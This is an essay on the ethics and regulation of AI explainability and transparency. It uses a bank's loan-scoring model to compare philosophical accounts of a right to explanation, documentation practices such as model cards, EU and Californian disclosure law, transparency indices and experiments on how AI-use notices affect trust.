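Sometimes people can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that someone can verify independently from those that nobody can verify. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy shows whether it was right. Similarly, when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves looked like a mistake to human observers, but the rest of the game showed that it was brilliant.

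No comparable test exists for "the best candidate for this job". Reasonable hiring committees disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the person a committee chooses does well, someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins puts the output of generative AI in the same category. People can check the factual claims in a text, but there is no correct text to compare it with.

Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value in either class. Where people can check the output, they don't need an explanation. Where they can't, they need to judge the considerations behind the output, which a second program can only estimate. This is like asking outsiders to explain a hiring committee's choice without speaking to the committee. He therefore recommends avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is a requirement.

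His distinction is useful, but his examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Doctors biopsy moles that the system classifies as cancerous but usually not those it classifies as harmless, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it spreads. Similarly, a bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refused every self-employed applicant could therefore keep an excellent record indefinitely. The bank could find the error by approving a small random sample of those applicants and waiting to see whether they repay. The examples also differ in timing, because doctors do a biopsy before treatment, while a bank discovers a default only after it has lent the money.

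Robbins's distinction also limits the argument from reliability. Validating a system requires correct answers to compare its outputs with. A claim that a hiring program is 85 per cent accurate depends on somebody's measure of a good candidate, and a rejected candidate may want to dispute the choice of that measure.

### The choices for a decision-maker

A bank that has a more accurate but opaque model can do several things with it, and each needs different evidence.

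| Choice | Example at the bank | What the bank should establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Use a readable model instead | A longer scorecard | How much accuracy it loses on the bank's own records |
| Let the opaque model decide | Automatic approval of small overdrafts | That it works for the bank's own customers and that mistakes are cheap to reverse |
| Let it advise | A score on the loan officer's screen | That officers decide better with the score than without it |
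| Give it a supporting role | A list of documents worth requesting | That officers can fully explain each refusal without mentioning the model |
| Do without it | Officers decide alone | That the mistakes it would have prevented are an acceptable cost |

Buijsman favours giving opaque systems supporting roles. He thinks we should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because they reduce people to checking a machine. He cares that people can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the system that helped them make it. One of his examples is a program for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, without determining whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors then decide from test results they understand, and can give those results as their reasons.

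His other examples give the machine more power. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged signs of cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers. But a woman whom neither flagged went home partly because an opaque system had found nothing. A radiologist can explain what he or she saw in the scan, but not why the system did not flag it.

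At a health insurer that Buijsman describes, an AI system pays out claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing its advice. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can give reasons. A bank could copy this by approving high-scoring applicants automatically and having officers read the remaining files without the score. Officers then couldn't rely on the score too much or too little. But approval can harm a borrower who can't afford the loan, so the bank could not assume, as the insurer does, that only refusals need explaining. If the model underrated Black applicants, more of them would have to wait for an officer and risk a refusal that similar White applicants never faced. Officers might give good reasons for each refusal, and the bank would find the disparity only by comparing who got automatic approval.

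## Deciding whether people are owed explanations whatever the results

Two banks could use the same scorecard and make the same decision about every application. One tells the people it refuses what they scored, what score they needed, and why it counts income, debt and years in the job. The other sends a one-line refusal. If the second bank's applicants miss out on something morally valuable, explanations matter for reasons beyond their effect on decisions.

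The comparison between the two banks depends on whether we hold equal only their first decisions or also what happens afterwards. The applicant who scored 80 and needed 100 learns from the explaining bank how much more income she needs, and a year later she applies again and succeeds. At the silent bank she guesses, pays off half her debt, and fails again. Someone who cares only about results can therefore prefer the explaining bank, even though both banks treated her first application identically.

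A stricter version of the test removes those later effects. The bank's figures about her are correct, she is about to move abroad and will never apply again, and nobody else will learn anything from her case. Anyone who values explanations only for their results must accept that the bank does nothing wrong by staying silent.

Many people will feel that it does. That feeling is weak evidence, because real institutions that refuse to explain themselves often have something to hide, and it is hard to forget this when we imagine one with nothing to hide. The test is more useful for showing what defenders of each theory must accept.

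### Knowledge and self-understanding

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, agrees that explanations help to secure fairness, trust, accountability and governance, but argues that they also have intrinsic value because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He gives three arguments, based on participation, knowledge and actualization (usually meaning the fulfilment of one's potential), and holds that each succeeds without the other two.

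If the reason to explain a refusal is that silence dehumanizes the applicant, explanation may seem to be just a means of preventing harm. Colaner's conclusion is easier to defend if silence is itself the dehumanizing treatment rather than a cause of it, much as ignoring a greeting is itself a snub. Explaining would then be part of treating her as a person, which gives the bank a reason to explain even in the strict test. But his claim is about systems that can't be explained. The applicant has a different complaint against the silent bank, and perhaps a worse one, because it could explain its scorecard in a minute and chooses not to.

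Knowledge is a strong candidate for being good in itself. A 2020 account of algorithmic transparency builds on this idea using ethical intuitionism, the theory that people can recognise several moral duties without deriving them from anything more basic. The British philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties such as keeping promises, helping others, acting justly and doing no harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it always counts but a weightier duty may override it. Robert Audi later extended the list and tied it to Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means.

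On the 2020 account, several of these duties together create a duty to make things knowable. Sharing knowledge helps people, keeping it from them can be unjust, and those who take on certain kinds of power implicitly promise to be open about it. Transparency has only instrumental value, because it helps people gain knowledge, which has intrinsic value.

The intuitionist view is closer than it seems to that of Turilli and Floridi, who deny that transparency is an ethical principle because disclosures can be neutral or harmful. Intuitionists answer that people can misuse liberty too, and nobody concludes that liberty isn't a value. Both sides think transparency is good for what it brings about, but intuitionists add that one of its results, knowledge, is worth having even if nobody uses it.

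In the strict test, the applicant lacks something good when the bank doesn't explain its refusal. But she would also gain knowledge by learning how much paper the bank bought last year. The 2020 account appeals to harm and respect to explain why the reasons for a refusal matter more. A defendant has a strong claim to know the inputs to a reoffending score because she may need them to fight an unfair sentence. Someone who asks the police what makes their number-plate cameras fail has a weak claim because the answer could help criminals escape, and withholding it doesn't harm the asker. These verdicts are sensible, but the intrinsic value of knowledge does little to support them.

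Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, better explain why this knowledge matters. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand the important parts of one's life and decide what to think and feel about them. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, for example, needed information for practical agency. The Red Cross refused her a job after a background check confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced a drug charge. Once Taylor knew how such checks went wrong, she could warn the next employer.

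In 2015 Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail had an accident that left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted to move him into her flat. Her building's manager screened him with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving the date, nature or outcome of any charge. Mikhail had no convictions, but the manager turned him down. Arroyo learned the basis for the refusal too late to do anything useful about it. Rubel and colleagues argue that she had a claim to the information anyway, because she needed it to exercise cognitive agency, that is, to decide for herself how to understand what had happened.

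Their argument starts from the claim that a kind lie can wrong someone even if it doesn't change what they do, because it keeps them from understanding their own situation. Withholding important information can have the same effect. The step from lying to silence is open to doubt, since a liar creates a false belief, while a bank that gives no explanation leaves the applicant to draw her own conclusions. But the bank has judged her on facts about her own life, and only the bank knows how. She may believe for years that it thought her dishonest when the problem was a recent change of job.

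Someone who cares only about results could count that false belief as a bad result. The disagreement would then be about what counts as a result, and anyone who includes people's understanding of their own lives already concedes most of what Rubel and colleagues want. Their demands are modest, since the applicant may need to know only that a program scored her, which factors mattered most and what the program's important limitations are.

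### Reasons that an officer can share

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, focus mainly on the bank officer who approves an AI system's recommendations. They draw on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that moral duties are reciprocal. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on merit must accept that the officer could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Both people must be able to share reasons and imagine changing places. Brand and Nannini argue that an AI system can't take part in this relationship, because it lacks human vulnerability and doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do.

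An officer who approves an output without knowing the reasons for it can only say that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini think he is acting as the system's instrument. An explanation lets him adopt or reject the reasons for the output, and so deal with the applicant person to person. They call the moral value of explainable AI instrumental because it helps people maintain this relationship.

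The officer could also cite the model's good record as a reason to accept its prediction, but that record gives the applicant nothing about her own case to accept or dispute. The argument from reciprocity therefore holds only if she is entitled to a judgement on her case, not just to a procedure that gets most cases right.

In the two-bank test, Brand and Nannini would first ask what the officers know. If the silent bank's officers have read the scorecard and agree with it, they act on their own reasons and fail only to tell the applicant what those reasons are. Brand and Nannini describe both sides as sharing reasons, which suggests that the officers should explain the decision to the applicant, but most of their argument supports only the officers' own need to understand it.

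### A right based on self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations, not just that there is some reason to give them. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

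Vredenburgh calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*, a group of abilities that let people look after their interests within an institution by having a say in its rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. These abilities matter most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid, because the institutions use force or control things people need. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he can neither obey the rules nor defend himself. Vredenburgh holds that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey.

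Opacity threatens these abilities. Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary model to score its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Bureaucracies can be just as opaque without computers, so Vredenburgh's argument applies to them too.

Vredenburgh also has to show that explanations protect people better than evidence of unfairness alone would. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence would not have known what it meant. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her for her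 credit score may not realise that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful proxy.

Decision-makers therefore owe people the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, people also need to know what generally produces the result the rule rewards. The bank would explain that it counts debt against applicants because heavily indebted borrowers default more often, and it would describe what tends to help borrowers repay. It would not have to reconstruct how a network reached each decision.

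The cost condition raises a dilemma, because explanations tailored to each person may be too expensive, while cheaper, general ones may be too vague to use. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free access to experts who can help them apply it. In Australia, a government program estimated benefit claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own files. When Indiana automated its welfare system, by contrast, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

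A general description of how the bank decides would not always be enough. If the bank recorded an applicant's debt wrongly, she could use the exact formula to show how much the error mattered. She could not do that if she knew only that the bank prefers high incomes, low debts and steady jobs. An expert with access to her file could find the error, so much of the practical value of a right to explanation depends on experts, who are also likely to be its most expensive part. Vredenburgh replies that an expert who sees many cases can spot patterns of unfairness that no single applicant would notice, which spreads the cost across those cases.

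In this argument, explanation is a means to a set of abilities, and a person can lack an ability without getting a worse result. A country might keep its criminal law secret and, by luck, convict only people who would have broken the law knowingly. Publishing the law would not have changed any verdict, but the people convicted never had a chance to obey it. In the strict test, the silent bank's applicant can't check the bank's decision, and that matters even if a check would have found nothing wrong.

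Someone who cares only about results could compare the ability to correct errors to insurance, which is worth having because we don't know whether we will need it. This comparison explains much of the value of self-advocacy, but not what is wrong with the secret law. Vredenburgh's case therefore values explanations as a means, but doesn't depend on their leading to better decisions.

### Publicity as part of legitimate power

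A means is separate from its end, so another means may serve the end just as well. Training is a means to winning a race, but a gifted runner may win without it. Crossing the line first is what winning consists of, so philosophers would call it *constitutive* of winning rather than a means to it. Nothing can replace a constitutive part, even if it has no value outside the thing it belongs to.

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that publicity is part of what makes power legitimate. AI lets a few people shape the prospects, choices and beliefs of many. Such power is normally permissible only if those who hold it have good aims, follow proper procedures and limits (which Lazar calls legitimacy), and have the right to exercise it (which he calls authority). Publicity means that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether power-holders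 meet the standards of legitimacy and authority.

Lazar imagines a state that uses its power well but whose citizens have no way to tell whether it follows its own rules. One purpose of the rules is to keep citizens the equals of those who govern them. Lazar thinks a social relationship consists partly of how the people in it understand it, so people who can't tell whether the state treats them as equals do not have an equal relationship with it.

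Lazar makes a similar argument about authority, which he bases on authorisation by the community. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and can't show that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over you, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

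The two examples support different amounts of transparency. A badge would solve the constable's problem without revealing how the computer picked him. The secret state supports more transparency, because citizens there need to know how officials make decisions. Lazar's claim about equality is open to dispute, though, because an employee who can't find out what her colleagues earn may still get equal pay. But she has to take her employer's word for it, which puts her in a weaker position even if the employer is honest. So Lazar's argument is more convincing about people's standing than about how well anyone treats them.

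He also argues that a community governs itself less fully if it doesn't know why its officials act as they do. He compares this to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and has good luck. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices for reasons she understands.

In the strict test, the silent bank would therefore lack something even if it never made a mistake. But Lazar thinks decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only partly to the person refused. They need to be able to explain their decisions or decision systems when the community asks, but they don't have to write to everyone they refuse. Where publicity would help an enemy or let people game a system, they can explain it in confidence to the community's representatives.

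Lazar's argument is also weaker for an ordinary bank than for a court. He distinguishes power that officials exercise in the community's name, power that companies exercise on its behalf, such as policing copyright online, and power that companies exercise only with its permission. A bank lending its own money mostly exercises the third kind. It must be able to show that it is authorised to lend, but it may not have to meet the stricter procedural standards. Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on whose power the bank exercises, so it gives applicants a stronger claim against a private lender than Lazar's does.

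### Accuracy, human opacity and system-wide reasons

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations can make decisions worse. To help people advocate for themselves, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people can't set the criteria in advance and have to discover them. For example, a university hiring a researcher may realise what it wants only when it reads an unusual application. If it had to give every candidate a reason that outsiders could check, it might fall back on counting publications.

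Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to detailed explanations, and that when people do have a claim to such explanations, it is based on legality, fairness and trust.

This objection hardly affects the scorecard, because the bank set its criteria before anyone applied and can state them without changing how it decides. It applies more to a bank that relies on a loan officer's overall impression when lending to new businesses. Vredenburgh could reply that she asks only for rules and the reasons behind them, but an open-ended decision may not follow a settled rule. She would then have to accept a vaguer explanation or a less accurate decision. The objection affects Lazar less, because he relies on fair procedure rather than self-advocacy.

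Lazar also answers London's argument, which is based on medical treatments that work for unexplained reasons. Trials can verify that these treatments work, and patients have reason to trust doctors, whose interests usually match their own. A loan applicant has less assurance, not least because the bank may profit from a decision that harms her.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object more broadly in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. This objection is serious if explanations are meant to catch errors. It is weaker against Vredenburgh, because a right of appeal can matter even to people who were correctly convicted. Still, the rarer the cases are, the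 less it is reasonable to spend on experts and paperwork.

People often can't explain their own decisions either, so a demand for explanations might seem to make human institutions illegitimate too. Lazar answers that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking, by saying which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who had authority to decide. Vredenburgh similarly thinks people can usually challenge a decision without knowing the decision-maker's real motives, and points out that American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns because motives are hard to establish. These replies make the demand easier for people and algorithms to meet, but they also weaken it. An officer biased against an applicant's accent can follow every procedure on paper, and only a comparison of many decisions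 is likely to expose the bias.

In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Pamuk doubts that individual explanations give people enough power. Suppose parents learn from a child protection program that they would keep their child if they moved house or gave up alcohol. They know how to keep their child, but they have to rearrange their lives to suit a system they can't question. Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the system as a whole, including its aim, how developers trained it, which errors it might make and who gains or loses.

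Pamuk's best example comes from the United Kingdom, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to predict grades. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one student that a higher class ranking would have improved her grade would not have revealed this pattern. The government explained that it had designed the algorithm to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. The public could then connect those choices to the students who lost out. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk notes that the algorithm was properly authorised and broke no law, so it satisfied Lazar's procedural standards, yet the public still judged it unfair.

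Giving reasons for the whole system does not replace giving reasons for individual decisions. The refused applicant could learn from reasons for the system why the bank counts years in the job and whom this disadvantages, but not that the bank recorded her debt wrongly. Vredenburgh's explanations already consist mostly of general rules, and Lazar accepts explanations of whole systems, so the three disagree less about what an explanation should contain than about who should be able to use it.

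### What each view asks of the bank

Buijsman distinguishes between arguments based on outcomes and arguments about procedure. The test of the two banks shows that we also need to distinguish between what is a means to fair procedure, what is part of it, and what is good in itself.

| View | Who defends it | What the silent bank lacks in the strict test | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
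| Purely outcome-based | Anyone who values explanations only for better results | Nothing | Explain when this improves decisions or what applicants do next |
| Instrumental to procedural goods | Vredenburgh; Brand and Nannini; Pamuk, for governments | The applicant's ability to check the decision, or the officer's grasp of the reasons | Give the rule and its reasons, provide free advice and an appeal, and make sure officers understand what they approve |
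| Constitutive | Lazar | Publicity, as far as the bank's kind of power requires it | Be able to show the community or its representatives that it acts within its authority |
| Intrinsic | Colaner; the intuitionist account, for knowledge but not for transparency | Humane treatment, or knowledge | Explain every refusal unless something weightier counts against it |

Rubel and colleagues' position falls between valuing transparency only as a means and valuing it in itself. Information about a background check is a means to practical agency, but understanding why the check went against you is arguably part of cognitive agency.

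The claim that transparency is only a means therefore doesn't settle whether people are owed explanations whatever the results. Vredenburgh accepts that explanations are a means but thinks institutions owe them even to people whose results would be the same without them. Lazar's argument goes further. If publicity is part of legitimate power, its value doesn't come only from its effects, and no other method can replace it.

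The four views hardly conflict over a three-parameter scorecard, because the bank can easily explain a refusal in a letter. They do conflict over a network with a million parameters that makes better decisions than any model the bank can explain. Someone who cares only about outcomes would keep the network. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so on her view the bank would have to stop using the network unless it could give applicants a simplified account of the network's rules that is accurate enough for them to use. Lazar might let a private lender keep the network, but would ask more of a public one. Someone who thinks explanation has intrinsic value would count its absence as a loss, but could still decide that the better decisions outweigh it.

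## Publishing information: notices, documentation and open source

A bank that decides to tell outsiders about its scoring system can publish anything from a one-line notice to the full records behind the model. Before choosing, it has to consider what each option would let someone check.

### From a notice to the training data

The least the bank can publish is a notice that it uses AI in its decisions. An applicant who reads it knows to ask for a person to review the file, but learns nothing about how the system works or how often it is wrong.

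Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller document, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers release this short document with a trained model to explain what the model is for, how they tested it and how well it did for different groups of people. The separate results matter because an average can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's approved borrowers default, and a tenth of all approved borrowers are self-employed. The default rate could be 1.5 per cent among the salaried and 6.5 per cent among the self-employed, and the loan officer needs to know the second figure. A system card covers a whole product in a similar way, including the filters and other safeguards around the model.

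Developers write these cards themselves, and many don't write them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a card, and the cards varied widely in structure and content.

| What the bank publishes | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
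|---|---|---|
| A notice that AI is in use | Whether the bank admits to using AI for this decision | How the system works and how well |
| A model or system card | Whether the stated purpose and tests are adequate, if the card is true | Whether the card is true |
| Code | Which inputs the program takes, the steps it follows, some programming mistakes | The rule that a trained model has learned |
| Weights, with code to run them | How the model treats any invented applicant | Which past loans produced that behaviour |
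| Training data | Errors, gaps and doubtful proxies in the records | How the bank uses the model's output |

These publications supplement one another. A researcher with the weights could show that the model gives self-employed applicants lower scores, but would need the data to find out whether past self-employed borrowers defaulted more often. But publishing that data would expose the borrowers, even with their names removed. Someone who had everything in the table still couldn't tell whether the bank runs the model it published. A bank could publish a threshold of 100 and apply one of 110, and only records of its decisions would show the difference.

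### Fitting the information to the audience

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, tried to make transparency testable in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. The standard names five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. For each audience, it describes levels of transparency from 0 (none) up to 5.

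*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained the draft. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training, so a loan officer could practise on invented applicants. At level 3, the officer can ask why the system has just refused an applicant, and at level 4, what it would do if the applicant's debt were 5 instead of 10. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs to know. Accident investigators would have little use for any of this, and their levels cover recordings of what the system did.

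The standard gives a buyer or regulator something definite to ask for. It doesn't specify which level a system should reach, and a bank could score 4 for its officers and 0 for the public. A refused applicant also doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups, since the officer uses the system.

*Transparency as Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2021) starts from what the public needs to judge a system as a whole. It proposes "design publicity", in which an organisation explains an algorithm as something people built for a purpose, without needing to give access to its parameters. A bank, for example, would publish the goal it set, how its designers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, how well the system achieves it, and evidence that the bank applies the system consistently.

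The American program that selected patients for extra care is a good test of design publicity. Its goal was to find the patients with the greatest needs, and its designers translated this into predicting what each patient would cost. Publishing those two facts together would have exposed the weak step, which the program's code would not have done, because any reader could then have asked whether the health system spends equally on equally ill people.

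Loi and colleagues also argue that if a system pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the organisation uses it consistently, each decision is justified, even when the prediction behind it turns out wrong. This is reasonable for errors that no system could avoid, but not for a refusal based on a wrongly recorded debt.

### What the law requires, and from when

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for notices, summarised here from the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. A company that develops a system meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people know it is AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Developers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that machines can detect it. Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by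 biometric data must tell the people exposed to it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. There are exceptions for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

If the bank's website has a chat assistant, customers must be able to tell that it is a machine. This rule doesn't cover the network that scores loans, because that network doesn't converse with anyone. Another part of the Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, help make decisions about them. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules on the ground that technical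 standards and national authorities weren't ready. The applicant therefore got a right to know that she is chatting with a machine well before the right to know that a machine has scored her. Data protection law already gives her some rights over automated decisions, however.

| Rules | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 50: notices, marks and labels | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
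| EU, Article 53: documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 |
| EU, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California, SB 53: safety frameworks and reports | 1 January 2026 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that doesn't change its model could remain exempt for years.

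Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Most of the information it requires is not made public. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the template as a six-page form covering public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data, synthetic data, and the removal of illegal content. A newspaper could use the completed form to find out whether a developer collected its articles, and then decide whether to assert its copyright.

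California's law came from a different concern, that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards and outsiders can test it. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators.

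Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who act as whistleblowers. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. SB 53 therefore relies more on trust than on verification, since a company has to disclose whether outsiders tested its model but doesn't have to allow such tests.

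### What developers publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. Companies could then respond to the draft scores.

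The average score was 40.69, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. They commonly published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score is due to test answers appearing in the training data.

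The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change in behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the group of companies changed too. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell by 37 points.

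In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher than the rest, earning about five times as many points on average for data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers can perhaps insist on documentation before they sign, but individual users can't. The scores also partly reflect how much work a company puts into answering the researchers' questions. Because every indicator counts equally, a company gains as much by publishing its organisational chart as by naming the outsiders who tested its model for dangerous abilities.

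Judging by the training-data summaries, a legal duty leads developers to publish more documents. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. Later that year, after enforcement had begun, the team's website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none the team could find. The site grades each summary for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. Small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best marks. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

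These grades depend on the team's own criteria, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary. But the list includes several models from IBM, which leads the Stanford index by a wide margin, so a company can be unusually open by one measure and still fail to produce a document that the law appears to require.

### Whether notices raise or lower trust

The European Commission wants the notices under Article 50 to "foster trust and integrity" in the information people receive. Experiments suggest that a notice can lower trust in whoever gives it.

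In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors and legal analysts. The researchers described a person or company, such as a professor grading coursework, and varied whether they disclosed using AI. Disclosure lowered trust every time. Students trusted the professor about 16 per cent less, investors trusted a firm that used AI in its advertising 18 per cent less, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. Gentler wording, such as adding that a person had checked the work, did not remove the effect. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI for such work isn't quite legitimate.

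They also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Even so, an individual can expect to lose more trust by disclosing than by concealing. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. On average, concealment then loses less trust whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. A law that requires everyone to disclose at least keeps honest designers from being at a disadvantage to silent rivals, although participants also trusted people less when disclosure was compulsory.

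Other results suggest that notices may have very little effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. Most believed the label, but it didn't significantly affect how much the argument changed their views. The average change was nearly ten points. The study measured persuasion rather than trust, so the findings are compatible, since readers may think less of an author and still accept the argument. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) similarly found that telling people an advertisement was personalised didn't significantly change their decisions.

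Whether lower trust counts as a failure depends on whether the earlier trust was warranted. If the professor's AI grades essays badly, students who trust the grades less have corrected a mistake. If it grades as well as the professor does, the notice has made them trust the grades too little. Schilke and Reimann's participants mostly couldn't tell how well the AI had done the work, so the experiments can't show whether their lower trust was justified. They may have reasoned sensibly that someone who uses AI has probably put in less effort, or they may have reacted to the word "AI".

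Telling people only that AI was used leads them to treat good and bad systems alike. If the professor added that the AI's grades differed from those of two human markers no more than the markers' grades differed from each other, students would have a reason to regain some trust. The Commission's aim could also succeed overall even if individual notices reduce trust. If nearly everyone complies, people who know that AI content is labelled have more reason to believe unlabelled content.

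### Disclosure that steers people

Hao Wang argued in 2022 that even accurate disclosure about an algorithm can manipulate people. His example is the FICO score, which more than 90 per cent of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The company behind it publishes the kinds of data it uses, where the data come from and which facts count. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, reconstructs Wang's argument in these steps:

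1. Published criteria tell people how a good borrower behaves, for instance that a good borrower pays every bill on time.
2. People adjust their behaviour to the criteria and come to see them as natural and objective, so they stop asking whether the scoring system is arbitrary or unfair.
3. Lenders, who have far more power than borrowers, profit from customers who have disciplined themselves in this way.
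4. To exploit people's weaknesses for one's own ends is to manipulate them, so transparency about the score can be manipulation.

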